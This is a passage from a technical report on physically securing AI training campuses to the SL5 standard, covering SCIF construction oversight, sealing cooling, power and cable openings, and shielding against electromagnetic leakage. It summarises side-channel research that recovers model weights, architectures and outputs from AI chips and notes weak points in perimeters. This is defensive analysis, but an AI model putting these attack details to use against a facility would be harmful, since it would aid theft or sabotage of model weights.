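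Other materials that can't be inspected travel from the US or another approved place under constant escort or in tamper-evident containers. If the courier loses sight of an escorted shipment, the builders can't use it in the SCIF. At the site, cleared staff keep approved materials in a locked store until the builders need them. Congress added a separate check for diplomatic buildings in December 1987, while the Moscow offices were still unfinished. Work on a SCIF at a US mission can't begin until the State Department certifies that the project is secure.

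**Inspection before the walls close.** The security manager can enter the site at any hour and must report departures from the plan within three business days. DoD's checklist covers whether walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, whether the insulation is firmly attached and whether workers have sealed every opening. It also recommends photographs of everything that later work will cover, such as studs, insulation, shielding and the first layer of wallboard. The photographs let an inspector check the construction years later without opening a wall, but they won't reveal a device inside a sealed component or one that someone planted after they were taken.

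**Final accreditation.** In the most dangerous locations abroad, specialists sweep a new SCIF for hidden devices before the official decides whether to accredit it. For overseas projects, the manual allows interim approval if the facility passes inspection but some paperwork is late.

Agencies do not publish how often these checks find anything. The case for them is based on the experience in Moscow and common sense, and an owner cannot determine from either how much checking is enough.

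### Which controls scale to an AI campus

The SL5 standard's section on facilities describes the finished building and does not mention a construction security plan. A company would have to take that part directly from ICD 705. For a US campus, the more lenient column of the table would apply, which requires no surveillance technicians and has no general rules for materials. Those rules assume that American builders and suppliers are fairly safe, whereas the SL5 standard assumes an attacker who may corrupt a supplier or recruit an insider anywhere.

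Thiergart and colleagues allow the site security manager to accredit the building, so one person could write the plan, inspect the work and approve the result. The simple remedy is to leave accreditation to the chief security officer.

A large AI campus can have thousands of construction workers on site at once. Identity checks, random searches and a list of everyone who worked there scale well because ordinary construction sites already have gates and badges, but constant observation doesn't. The manual leaves the number of surveillance technicians to each project's plan. If a plan required one for every 20 workers, a site with 5,000 workers would need 250 technicians on every shift. A private company also can't grant the technicians government clearances.

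Companies could copy the overseas rules' distinction between general construction and finish work. Ordinary crews would pour the foundations and put up the steel, and a smaller group of vetted workers would close the walls and install the locks and alarms. This reduces the number of people to vet, but the devices in Moscow were in the concrete, which ordinary crews would pour under this arrangement. For a Red Zone, the company would at least want someone to watch the concrete pours and check any slabs cast elsewhere, though the foundations of an office car park don't need these precautions.

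Vague room labels on drawings do little to protect an AI campus, though they work for a secret room inside a large government building. The campus blueprints may already be in a public permit file, and dozens of subcontractors need drawings to do their jobs. Nearly all the racks at a training site may hold model weights, so an intruder has little need to find a particular room. It is still worth restricting the drawings that show alarm wiring, guard posts and the rooms that hold encryption keys. The company can give the planning authority what it needs for fire safety and, where local law permits, ask it to keep the security details out of the public file.

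**Materials and factory-built modules.** Buying at random works for wallboard, cable and paint, but not for a transformer that the manufacturer builds to order over many months with the customer's name on the paperwork. Many campuses also use power and cooling modules that arrive almost complete, and a 500 MW site needs hundreds of them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center defines an item as uninspectable if the site lacks the means to inspect it, which would often be true of a sealed module full of electronics.

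Prefabricated modules must meet the same rules. The manual warns that manufacturers' claims to build to SCIF standards "may not be accurate", and the official must check the product before accrediting it. A company could station inspectors at the factory, photograph each type of module before workers close it, and seal the modules for the journey. This is easier when a site orders 200 identical units, because inspectors can learn one design thoroughly and compare the rest with it. They would still have trouble finding a change inside a chip or a small controller.

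Even the overseas rules for materials exempt equipment on an adjoining roof if it does not pass through the secure perimeter. This makes sense if the aim is to protect secrets, but tampering with a rooftop chiller could still stop a training run. A company worried about sabotage therefore has to check equipment outside the perimeter too.

A factory inspection is wasted if a subcontractor then buys different equipment. Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, a report for the Security Industry Association, describes security specifications of more than 70 pages that name exact models and part numbers. Owners often can't see what subcontractors order, and cheaper replacements go unnoticed until one fails. Dunton recommends that owners demand serial numbers and software versions for security equipment, and accept it only after it passes a test. These records would also help detect a malicious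 substitution if someone compares them with the installed equipment.

Dunton runs a security business and gives no figures for how common these failures are, but her account is plausible. It suggests a problem more basic than espionage, because an owner who can't tell whether a contractor installed the right camera is unlikely to notice that someone modified it.

### Running halls next to building work

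Dunton describes campuses that open in overlapping phases, with one hall running while builders work on the next. Security installers may have days instead of weeks to get each new area ready. Sometimes the perimeter system isn't working when the data center opens, and the owner relies on temporary measures until contractors fix it.

Using a secure facility before it is accredited would break ODNI's *ICD 705*. A company that follows the same rule has to finish a hall's walls, doors and alarms before it loads any protected weights there. It can accredit the whole building at once, which leaves expensive chips idle until construction ends, or accredit one hall at a time.

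Accrediting each hall separately creates extra work, because every hall needs its own complete perimeter and the wall it shares with an unfinished hall temporarily becomes an outside wall. DoD instead advises planners to combine neighbouring SCIFs where they can, because one large SCIF needs fewer alarms and less paperwork than several small ones. A campus could accredit halls separately at first and merge them later, but inspectors would then have to re-inspect the old boundary, since builders may have had access to one side of it for months.

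For renovations, the manual requires a barrier that keeps builders away from the working area and blocks their view of it. Dunton recommends similar measures for live campuses, with separate access zones, temporary cameras, a clearly marked boundary and a rehearsed response to incidents. These measures are affordable for sites of almost any size. The boundary is harder to secure where systems cross it, because workers eventually have to connect the new hall to the power, cooling and fibre that serve the running one. The plan should treat those connections as separate jobs, with named workers, an escort and an inspection afterwards.

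DoD also asks designers to leave both sides of a secure wall accessible above ceilings and below raised floors, so that inspectors can examine the wall after the room opens. On a campus where builders will work for years, these later inspections may be as useful as the first. If pipes and cable trays block both sides, inspectors can't easily check whether someone in a neighbouring space has drilled through.

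A company could also use a new hall for less sensitive work until the accreditation is ready. This would earn money from the chips, but the hall would have a history of uncontrolled use. When an agency expands an overseas SCIF into space with such a history, the manual requires "maximum demolition" of the new area, which in practice means stripping out as much as possible. A company in the US would not have to go so far, but it would at least need to search the hall thoroughly before moving protected weights in.

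### Whether a finished site can be upgraded

Thiergart and colleagues argue that the capabilities in their standard "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent". A company can meet both their target of 2028 or 2029 and their six-month limit for switching to SL5 only if it does most of the physical work first. During the six months it could bring in extra guards, enforce the escort rules and disconnect the training network, but the walls would already have to be in place.

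Experience with SCIFs supports the first part of this argument. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield says in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) that planning, building and accrediting secure space usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer. A two-year project would have to start by the end of 2026 to be ready by the end of 2028. In *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore write that accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. They also warn that upgrading the walls and structure of a SCIF can cost more than rebuilding it, and that tenants have to move out during the work.

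Both firms sell advice on such projects, and their figures are for government SCIFs, which are mostly offices. A company that accredits its own building doesn't have to wait for a government official. AI companies also build unusually fast. xAI says it turned a disused factory in Memphis into the first Colossus data center in 122 days in 2024. At that pace, six months might not seem so short for the physical work alone, but much of the time in a secure project goes on checks and approvals. A company that rushes them may finish the building without assurance that it is secure.

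Partial retrofit is easier to justify. The manual allows an existing wall of brick, concrete or similarly solid material if it meets the standard, and many data halls already have concrete walls. The official can also approve a non-standard method that gives equal protection. Owners can add cameras, alarms, stronger doors and entry vestibules to a working building, though this sometimes causes disruption. The embassy in Moscow ended up as a partial retrofit, with new secure floors on top of a structure that the US did not trust.

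Some features of a building are much harder to change later. An owner can't move a hall away from a public road, and fitting continuous shielding around a room full of running racks would probably mean emptying it. Halls that share power and cooling are also hard to separate. Missing construction records are hard to replace because nobody can photograph the inside of a wall after the builders have closed it or reliably reconstruct who worked there. A hall with excellent walls but no records may be good enough for SL3. For SL5, the owner would have to open up parts of the building or accept a doubt that later inspections can't fully remove.

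Changes to ICD 705 make it risky to install everything now. Stolley and colleagues reported in October 2025 that an update had already introduced much heavier shielding, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. But Cushman & Wakefield wrote in 2026 that the 2021 version still applies, that a revision is on its way, and that a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the requirement for contractors to submit upgrade plans. The later account probably describes the current position better. Either way, a company that builds exactly to the 2021 rules may have to upgrade again, so it makes sense to leave room for more shielding and separate utilities.

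A company that is still expanding a campus can improve its security without rebuilding everything. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, for example, most of the planned capacity is still to come. The company can harden the halls it is still designing, move its most valuable models into them when they open, and use the older halls for work that needs less protection. This doesn't help if one training run needs the entire campus, because the model's weights would also be in the old halls.

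On balance, Thiergart and colleagues are right about the building's structure and records, but less so about doors, alarms and guards, which an owner can improve quite quickly. A developer that isn't ready to pay for SL5 can still, at little cost during construction, have someone photograph each wall before it is closed up and keep a list of the people who built it.

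## Openings in the perimeter for cooling, power and cables

Even a well-built data hall needs holes in its walls for power, fibre and cooling water. SCIF builders call any opening for a pipe, duct, cable or conduit a penetration, which here does not mean a break-in or a test of a computer network. An intruder who faces thick concrete will look for a badly closed hole instead, and a training site has far more holes than the kind of office ICD 705 usually covers.

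### The six sides of a secure room

A secure perimeter includes the floor and ceiling as well as the walls. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's manual for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) requires floors and ceilings to resist break-ins and muffle sound to the same standard as walls. This matters in data halls because pipes and cable trays often run above a suspended ceiling or below a raised floor, where nobody sees the openings made for them during normal work.

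The manual suggests three types of wall:

- **Wall A** has three layers of wallboard, each 16 mm thick, on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation between the studs.
- **Wall B** adds a steel mesh on the inner side of the studs, which builders weld, screw or clip in place.
- **Wall C** adds plywood at least 13 mm thick on the inner side instead of the mesh.

For SCIFs abroad, the manual refers builders to walls B and C where the perimeter must withstand five minutes of forced entry. Vaults are much stronger, with at least 20 cm of reinforced concrete on every side or a lining of welded steel plate.

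The choice of wall depends partly on whether secret material stays in the open when a room is empty. It does in a data hall with ordinary racks, because these aren't government-approved safes. Open storage normally requires wall B or C, but wall A is enough if the site has Security in Depth. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count as Security in Depth if the accrediting official agrees. An AI campus in the US could therefore comply with the manual with only wallboard between its model weights and the corridor.

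That would be a poor choice against the attacker in the SL5 standard. If a hall already has concrete walls, its openings are likely to be weaker than the walls.

### What the manual requires for openings

The figures below come from version 1.5.1 of the manual, dated July 2021. Cushman & Wakefield expects a revision, so designers should check the figures again before they order anything.

The first requirement is to keep openings in the walls, floor and ceiling to a minimum. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building may not run through a SCIF unless the official approves protective measures. Electrical supplies should enter at one point, as should telecommunications cables where possible, and an inspector should be able to see them. Grouping cables makes an extra one easier to notice.

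Staff must also account for every telecommunications cable from its point of entry, usually by labelling it with its exact use. They remove unused cables. If they can't remove a metal cable, they strip it, bind it to the others and ground it where it crosses the perimeter. They disconnect, cap and label unused fibres. Builders may install empty conduits for later expansion if they fill them with sound-absorbing material and cap the ends.

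If a vent or duct through a perimeter wall has an opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres, or the area of a sheet of A4 paper), builders must fix permanent bars or a grille across it to keep people from crawling through. A drawing in the manual labels this barrier a "man-bar". The bars are steel, at least 13 mm thick, and welded into a grid with 15 cm spacing. A long, narrow opening less than 15 cm across doesn't need bars, and neither does a duct with permanent metal sound baffles no more than 15 cm apart.

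Builders fit an access port, normally on the secure side, so that an inspector can check that the bars are still in place. The port may go on the outer side only if that area is also controlled and the port has an approved high-security lock.

Builders must also close any gap between a duct and the surrounding wall. *What does the Tech Spec say about penetrations in SCIFs and SAPFs?*, a guide by the SCIF contractor Adamo Security, calls for a full acoustic seal around every penetration. A continuous seal is useful even where muffling speech is unnecessary, because an inspector can see whether someone has disturbed it.

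The single-entry rule conflicts with ordinary data center practice, which is to bring in power and fibre by at least two separate routes so that one fire or digging accident can't stop the whole site. A single entry would be easier to inspect but also easier to sabotage. The manual says electrical supplies "should" enter at one point, which leaves room for judgement. A sensible compromise for a training site is two entries far apart, with the cables at each one grouped and labelled.

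### Carrying 100 MW of heat through a wall

The manual has no size limit for pipes, and a SCIF with a few dozen desks has little need for one. Cooling a large training site takes so much water that the question becomes important. The flow required is the heat divided by the water's heat capacity and its rise in temperature:

flow = 100,000 kW ÷ (4.19 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 2,400 kg per second

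Cooling 100 MW takes 2.4 cubic metres of water per second. If the water moves at 2.5 metres per second, the pipes need a combined cross-section of 0.96 square metres. A pipe with an inside diameter of 300 mm provides about 0.071 square metres, so the site needs 14 of them to bring water in. It needs another 14 to carry the warm water out, for a total of 28 before any spares.

Designers can reduce the number of pipes. If the water warms by 20 °C instead of 10 °C, the system needs half the flow and only 14 pipes. With a 10 °C rise, eight 600 mm pipes are enough, but each is wide enough for a person to crawl through when empty.

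Cooling with outside air would require much larger openings. Removing 100 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 8,300 cubic metres of air per second. At 5 metres per second, that flow needs more than 1,600 square metres of inlets and the same area of outlets. A hall that relies on outside air is therefore poorly suited to a hardened perimeter. Liquid cooling greatly reduces the area needed, provided that the remaining warm air stays inside the hall and passes over water-cooled coils. The hall then needs air ducts only for safety systems and fresh air for people.

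Each 300 mm water pipe has a cross-section of about 110 square inches, slightly above the limit for ducts. If an official applied that limit to pipes, a designer could comply by using 250 mm pipes instead. The limit is meant to make the wall safer, but the site would then need 40 pipes instead of 28, adding 12 holes to the wall.

The limit makes little sense for a pipe full of moving water. Nobody can crawl through such a pipe, and opening it would cause a flood and a pressure drop that operators would notice quickly. Bars inside the pipe would also slow the water and catch debris.

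But technicians drain pipes for repairs, and a campus built in phases may have dry pipes waiting for the next hall. A dry 300 mm pipe is too narrow for most adults but wide enough for tools or a stolen drive. A site could reasonably treat a full pipe as a closed part of the wall and a dry one as a duct. Whoever drains a pipe would then have to fit a locked metal plate over the open end or post a guard until the water is back. Spare pipes should have welded or bolted steel caps, because the filling that the manual requires for empty conduits is meant mainly to block sound.

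A heat exchanger at the perimeter is a more permanent solution. In a plate heat exchanger, water from the hall and water from outside flow on opposite sides of thin metal plates and never mix. Even if both circuits are dry, anyone reaching in from outside finds only channels a few millimetres wide. The manual accepts closely spaced baffles in place of bars, so an official could reasonably accept an exchanger on the same grounds. Many liquid-cooled halls need exchangers anyway to keep dirty water away from the chips, so the extra cost may come mainly from placing them at the perimeter.

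Builders usually pass a large pipe through a wider sleeve to leave room for insulation and for the pipe to move slightly as it warms and cools. The gap between the pipe and the sleeve is too narrow to require bars under the duct rule, but it still has to be sealed. A rigid seal may crack as the pipe moves, so the seal has to be flexible and inspectors have to recheck it. Metal pipes can also carry electrical signals, so they need grounding or an insulating joint.

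The number of power cables depends mainly on the voltage at which they cross the wall. At 480 volts, a 2.5 MW power pod in Challa and colleagues' design draws about 3,000 amps in each of three phases. If one heavy cable carries 400 amps, the pod needs 24 cables, and a 100 MW site needs 960. At 13,800 volts, the current falls to about 105 amps, so each pod needs only three cables, or 120 for the site.

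Bringing power in at a higher voltage cuts the number of cables by seven-eighths, but it puts the transformers inside the perimeter, which adds heat, fire risk and electricians to maintain them. Busway, which consists of solid metal bars in a sealed casing, can carry a large current at low voltage through one opening per pod. Busway seems better for most halls because it keeps the electricians outside.

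### Rack, hall, building or campus

Extending the secure perimeter to include equipment such as transformers reduces the number of openings, but it also brings in everyone who maintains that equipment. The SL5 standard requires Red Zones to be complete enclosures without gaps, and requires openings for ventilation, power and fire suppression to "maintain perimeter integrity". It sets no maximum size for an opening and has no specific rule for cooling water.

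The table compares four choices for Challa and colleagues' modeled 500 MW site, which has 34 halls and 5,000 racks of 100 kW each. The pipe counts are based on the same water speed and temperature rise as the example above.

| Perimeter | Cooling lines that cross it | Maintenance | People inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rack | 10,000 hoses, each about 35 mm wide | Every server repair opens the perimeter | Nobody |
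| Each hall | About 136 pipes of 300 mm | Rack repairs are inside, but most power and cooling work can stay outside | Rack and network technicians |
| Each building | About 136 pipes of 300 mm, or 34 of 600 mm | Pumps, batteries and transformers in the building are inside | Electricians, plumbers and perhaps office staff as well |
| Whole campus | Only supply and waste water, if the cooling plant is on site | Everything is inside | Everyone, including builders and delivery drivers |

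**Racks.** A perimeter around each rack keeps people out most effectively, but two coolant hoses, two power feeds and one bundle of fibre make five openings per rack, or 25,000 for the site. Technicians would also have to open the perimeter whenever they replaced a part. The SL5 standard's shielded rack enclosures can serve as an inner layer, but a thin metal cabinet that technicians regularly open is a weak choice for the only perimeter.

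A fence has no ceiling, so a fenced campus can't meet the six-sided rule. The campus can count as Security in Depth, which is a better use for it.

The realistic choice is therefore between halls and buildings. It depends largely on the people who maintain the plant, because Thiergart and colleagues would require an escort for most of them in a Red Zone. If the model site's 800 battery-backed supplies and 2,400 distribution units were all inside the perimeter and each needed two visits a year, the site would have 6,400 escorted visits a year, or about 18 a day. Moving the battery rooms outside would remove a quarter of those visits.

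Cabling between halls is a reason to enclose them in one larger perimeter. One training run may use every hall on the site, and its network needs huge numbers of fibres between them. If each hall is a separate Red Zone, that traffic repeatedly leaves one secure area and enters another, and the standard requires protected conduit for traffic from a Weight Enclave that crosses the perimeter. The manual lets secure communication lines pass through a SCIF to reach an adjacent one through a shared wall, but this doesn't help with halls at opposite ends of a campus.

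For a training site, the best arrangement is probably one perimeter around a block of adjoining halls, with power and cooling equipment in service corridors outside it. The fibres between halls then stay inside the perimeter, and most electricians and plumbers never have to enter it. The standard allows this because the corridors can be Black Zones.

**Shared utilities.** Service corridors also partly answer the task force's open question about utilities shared by several Red Zones. The main pipes and power lines can run along the corridor, with a separate branch, shut-off valve and heat exchanger for each zone. No zone's utilities then pass through another zone, and technicians can shut off one branch without stopping the rest. A failure in the main pipe would still affect every zone, so this arrangement protects confidentiality better than uptime.

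Control systems can undo this separation. Cooling plant works more efficiently when it receives temperature readings from the racks, but a data cable carrying them out of the hall may create a network path, which a Black Zone must not have. Operators can avoid most of the problem by measuring the water's temperature and pressure in the corridor, after it has left the hall, though they lose some detail about individual racks. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires SCIF owners to list every outside connection to such building systems, including remote monitoring, and the same list would be useful here.

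### A register of openings

A contractor who adds a cable can leave an unsealed hole in a wall that the company has already approved. SCIF owners already keep some of the records that would reveal such a hole. In the checklist that ODNI published with the 2020 edition of the manual, owners provide a floor plan showing every ventilation duct that crosses the perimeter, with its size. They also describe how they protect ducts over 96 square inches and where the inspection ports are.

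An AI site needs a similar record for every kind of opening. Each opening would have a number painted beside it on both sides of the wall and an entry in the register giving its location and size, what passes through it, how it is closed and when someone last inspected it. The entry should include a photograph of the finished seal. It should also name the person responsible for the opening, because the cooling, electrical and network teams can otherwise each assume that another team has closed it. The register would also help an attacker, so access to it should be as restricted as access to the alarm drawings.

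Any change would then follow a fixed order:

1. The team that wants a new or altered opening explains why an existing one won't do.
2. Security, fire safety and the engineers responsible for the plant approve the design.
3. Vetted or escorted workers make the opening and close it temporarily whenever they leave.
4. Someone who did not do the work inspects the permanent seal from both sides and photographs it.
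5. The owner updates the register before the new pipe or cable goes into service.

The fifth step matters most when people are in a hurry, because after it the security team can no longer easily delay the work.

For SCIFs, the manual requires the security officer to immediately report any change that affects security and to inspect the facility every year. The accrediting official reviews the facility at least every five years, or sooner after modifications. The owner of a data hall may replace the chips and much of the cooling within five years, so a company should re-inspect the affected openings after every cooling or cable upgrade, and check neighbouring seals that workers may have disturbed.

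Checking every opening is practical for halls. If each of the 34 halls had 60 openings and each check took ten minutes, one full round would take 340 hours. Checking 25,000 openings at the racks would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference in inspection time is another reason not to rely on racks as the main perimeter.

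An official who considers a SCIF unsatisfactory, for example because of a bad opening, can suspend its accreditation. Staff must then close it and move the secret material elsewhere until the fault is fixed. A data center company's own security chief will be reluctant to shut down a hall over a missing seal, because one hall in the 500 MW example represents about $560 million of investment on Epoch AI's cost assumptions. The company would do better to agree in advance on temporary measures, such as a guard at the opening and a deadline for the repair, and to write down which faults require an immediate shutdown.

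### Fire rules and inspection in practice

Fire codes sometimes require openings that weaken physical security. For example, some fire-suppression systems flood a room with gas, which can raise the pressure enough to damage the walls unless the room has a relief vent. That vent may well be large enough to need bars. Ducts through fire-rated walls generally need dampers that close in a fire, and technicians must be able to reach the dampers for testing. A single access port can sometimes serve both the damper and the bars if their designers coordinate early enough.

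Seals have to satisfy both fire and soundproofing rules. US building codes generally require tested fire-stopping materials where pipes and cables cross a fire-rated wall, and a sealant that only blocks sound may not qualify. Because cable openings change often, a designer should choose a product that meets both requirements and that workers can remove and replace cleanly.

The manual defers to safety law in several places. For instance, perimeter doors must comply with the building code. It normally forbids emergency announcement systems with parts outside the perimeter, but allows them where life-safety rules require them, provided all the incoming wiring enters at one point. A private company is even less able to refuse safety requirements, because the local fire authority can stop it from using the building.

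A sprinkler pipe has to be strong and reliable in a fire, but a continuous metal pipe can carry signals out of a secure room. In MeyerFire's *sprinkler pipe penetration of security wall* (2019), an online discussion for fire-protection engineers, one participant advised crossing the secure wall only once if possible. He described a short plastic section between two lengths of steel as an electrical break, and said he normally also asked for grounding as a precaution.

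NightME, an anonymous mechanical engineer on another forum, used a similar plastic section for smaller pipes and an insulating gasket for larger ones. The engineer admitted that this did not strictly meet the Defense Department's criteria but said that it had never failed an inspection. The inspectors may have judged the method equally safe, which the rules allow, or they may not have noticed the difference. A single forum post about government SCIFs isn't enough to tell which, and it is even weaker evidence of how openings in an AI data hall tend to fail.

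The manual's requirements guard against gaps around ducts, insulation that slides down inside a wall, cables that nobody can identify, and bars that nobody can see. Cable openings are probably the most likely to fail at an AI site because people change them most often. A company that inspects its own halls can learn more by recording the cause of every fault and comparing the results across halls. It can also test its inspectors by leaving a harmless defect, such as an unlabelled cable that connects to nothing, and checking whether they find it at the next inspection.

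## Signals that leak through walls, pipes and power lines

Electronic equipment produces radio and electrical signals, called emanations, whenever it runs, and some of them depend on the data it is processing. The radio signals can escape through a gap too small for a hand, and the electrical ones can travel along a metal pipe even if it is well sealed. TEMPEST began as a classified US codename. According to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security*, the term now covers both the interception of emanations and the standards meant to suppress them.

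### How equipment leaks

A chip's transistors draw a small pulse of current each time they switch, so its current varies with the work it does and, to a lesser extent, with the data. Wires and circuit boards act as weak antennas and turn some of this variation into radio waves. The waves can induce currents in a nearby cable or pipe, which carries the signal through the wall. The equipment's total power draw also varies, so anyone who can measure the current in the supply line gets a rough record of what the machine is doing.

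The trade magazine Power Systems Design describes signals on outgoing cables as a more critical threat than radio emission. Unintended radio waves weaken quickly as they spread, and guards can keep eavesdroppers at a distance, but a cable carries the signal beyond the guarded area.

### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Researchers have read model weights by holding a probe against the chip. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. They assumed the attacker could open the device, knew the model's structure and could record the chip's emissions while it processed many known inputs. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the emissions would vary from input to input if the guess were right, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings.

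Recording took ten days on one board and one day on the other. After another day or two of preparation, the analysis recovered one weight every five or six minutes. That is fast enough for a small model, but at five minutes each, a trillion weights would take 9.5 million years. An attacker can divide the work among a million computers, but it would still take more than nine years.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large models, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image model. In the best case they needed about 10,000 recordings to identify a weight, whereas the earlier attack needed millions.

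They also placed an antenna one metre from a consumer graphics card (GPU), with a sheet of glass in between, and tried to recover three weights of a small language model. In each case, they assumed that the attacker already knew the seven neighbouring weights. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. The experiment shows that information about weights can be picked up at that distance, but the researchers say that exploiting it "is not yet practical".

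A model's structure is easier to recover than its weights. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports separating a model's layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and estimating their settings with 94 percent accuracy. The work used five high-end consumer GPUs at distances of up to six metres, in some cases through walls. A rival could learn something about a company's algorithms this way without obtaining a working model.

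Prompts and answers can leak too. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a probe under the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, while it ran a small language model. In 97 percent of cases, they correctly identified which of 50 sensitive words the model had produced. For words that were not in the recordings used to train the attack, the correct word was among the top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000, in 67 percent of cases. They had made the task easier by fixing the processor's speed and using a timing signal to line up their recordings. The result still matters to AI laboratories because a rival can use a model's outputs to train an imitation.

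Studies of data center chips have recovered much less. *Energon* (2025) found that language models of different sizes left distinct power traces on an Nvidia A40. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings.

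Gargiulo and Kulp want inspectors to use such sensors to check whether companies comply with AI agreements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same kind of probe on the same model of chip, and assumes that the site's operator can't touch the sensor. A spy couldn't assume that, and would first have to plant the sensor inside a server that the operator controls.

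### From one chip to a hall of thousands

None of these experiments took place in a working hall full of AI chips. In such a hall, thousands of chips emit at once, which helps the defender by masking the signal from any one chip. If 10,000 chips emit equally strong but unsynchronised signals, their combined noise is about 100 times as strong as the signal from one. Averaging recordings reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so a listener who can't single out one chip would need roughly 10,000 times as many, or 20 billion instead of the two million in *Kraken*.

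This is a rough estimate, and a directional antenna or a planted sensor would improve the attacker's chances. Weights are also harder to recover during training than from a finished model that answers questions for months. The attacks rely on recording the same weights many times, and a training run changes them at every step, typically about once a second.

The more chips a site has, the easier it is to detect what they do together. In most large training runs, all the chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated how this cycle would appear on a meter for a whole site. If the operator didn't try to hide, the paper's method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needed only five minutes of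 data at two readings a second.

Inference is less regular. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips moving rapidly between reading prompts, writing answers and standing idle, so a site's load depends on how closely these states coincide across chips. Fluctuations generally add up when machines are synchronised and partly cancel out when they run independently.

Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off their detector. But grid operators already have to manage these power swings, so the basic signal is real. A foreign intelligence service with a meter on the supply line could probably learn when a training run starts, pauses and ends. That may help it judge a laboratory's progress or time an act of sabotage, but it would not reveal the model's weights.

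### Why openings limit a shield

A metal enclosure blocks radio waves by reflecting and absorbing them. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB of reduction cuts the power to a tenth, so a 100 dB shield lets through one ten-billionth of it. Ordinary sheet steel is thick enough at most radio frequencies, and the weak points are usually doors, seams and the openings for utilities.

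A round metal pipe lets a radio wave travel through it only if the wave is short enough to fit. The lowest frequency that fits, called the cutoff, depends on the inside diameter *d* in millimetres. For a pipe full of air:

cutoff ≈ 176 / d GHz

Well below the cutoff, the wave fades as it moves along the pipe:

attenuation ≈ 32 dB × length / diameter

A pipe four times as long as it is wide weakens signals well below its cutoff frequency by about 128 dB. Above that frequency, extra length makes little difference.

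The large cooling pipes described in the previous section have an inside diameter of 300 mm, which gives a cutoff of about 0.6 GHz when they are dry. The signal Horvath and colleagues recorded through glass in *Kraken* was at 2.565 GHz, so it would pass through a dry pipe of this size. To block it, a dry pipe would need an inside diameter of less than 69 mm.

A pipe full of water lets through lower frequencies than an empty one. Radio waves are about nine times shorter in water than in air, so a full 300 mm pipe has a cutoff of only about 65 MHz. Water also absorbs radio energy, but much less at low frequencies. At room temperature, pure water absorbs less than 1 dB per metre at 100 MHz, about 40 dB per metre at 1 GHz and well over 100 dB per metre at 2.565 GHz. A full pipe is therefore most likely to leak signals between about 65 MHz and several hundred megahertz. Dissolved salts increase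 the absorption, but a designer can't rely on this without testing the actual coolant.

**Air vents.** Even a very large air vent can block radio waves if builders fill it with metal honeycomb. A cell 3.2 mm wide has a cutoff of about 55 GHz, and at a depth of 25 mm the formula gives 250 dB of attenuation. Real panels block less, mainly because of the joint between the panel and the wall, but they can be good enough for a room that needs 100 dB of shielding.

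The same idea works for water. A short section of pipe could hold a bundle of metal tubes, each 5 mm wide and 300 mm long. In theory, this weakens signals by more than 100 dB at every frequency, because the tubes are below cutoff up to about 4 GHz and the water absorbs higher frequencies. But narrow tubes can clog, and they make the pumps work harder.

A heat exchanger at the perimeter may be the better choice for a large hall. If its plates are welded or brazed, continuous metal separates the water inside the hall from the water outside, so radio waves have no open path through the water. Many plate exchangers have rubber gaskets instead, which can let signals out at the edges. With either type, builders have to join the metal casing to the shield all the way round.

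A locked plate over the end of a drained pipe keeps out tools, but it blocks radio waves only if it makes metal-to-metal contact around the whole rim.

### Filtering the power supply

An ordinary power cable running through the wall of a shielded room defeats most of the shielding, because it picks up signals inside and carries them out. A power filter lets the mains current through and blocks higher frequencies. According to Power Systems Design, a TEMPEST-grade filter must also stop signals on the secret side of the circuit from bypassing it and reaching the clean side. Installers usually prevent this by mounting the filter in the shield, with its input and output on opposite sides.

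Every amp of the supply has to flow through the filters, so their location decides their size. For a three-phase supply, the current in each phase is:

current = power / (√3 × voltage × power factor)

The table is based on an assumed power factor of 0.95, a measure of how efficiently the equipment uses current. The hall is one of 34 at the 500 MW model site.

| Load behind the filter | Current per phase at 13,800 V | Current per phase at 415 V |
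|---|---|---|
| Site of 100 MW | 4,400 A | 146,000 A |
| Hall of 14.7 MW | 650 A | 21,500 A |
| Power pod of 2.5 MW | 110 A | 3,700 A |
| Rack of 100 kW | Not normally supplied at this voltage | 150 A |

If one filter can carry 400 amps, the hall needs about 160 filters at 415 volts but only six at 13,800 volts. High-voltage filters need much more insulation, and manufacturers might have to custom-build them. Filtering at 13,800 volts would also require the transformers to be inside the shield, so keeping them in an outside corridor makes filtering harder.

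Filters on each rack would be an ordinary size, but a 100 MW site with about 1,000 racks would need about 6,000 of them. That assumes two three-phase supplies per rack and one filter per phase, not counting any for neutral wires.

These filters do not hide the training cycle that Kimpson and colleagues describe. The cycle repeats about once a second, far slower than the mains frequency of 50 or 60 cycles a second, so it appears as a slow swing in the mains current, which the filters are built to pass.

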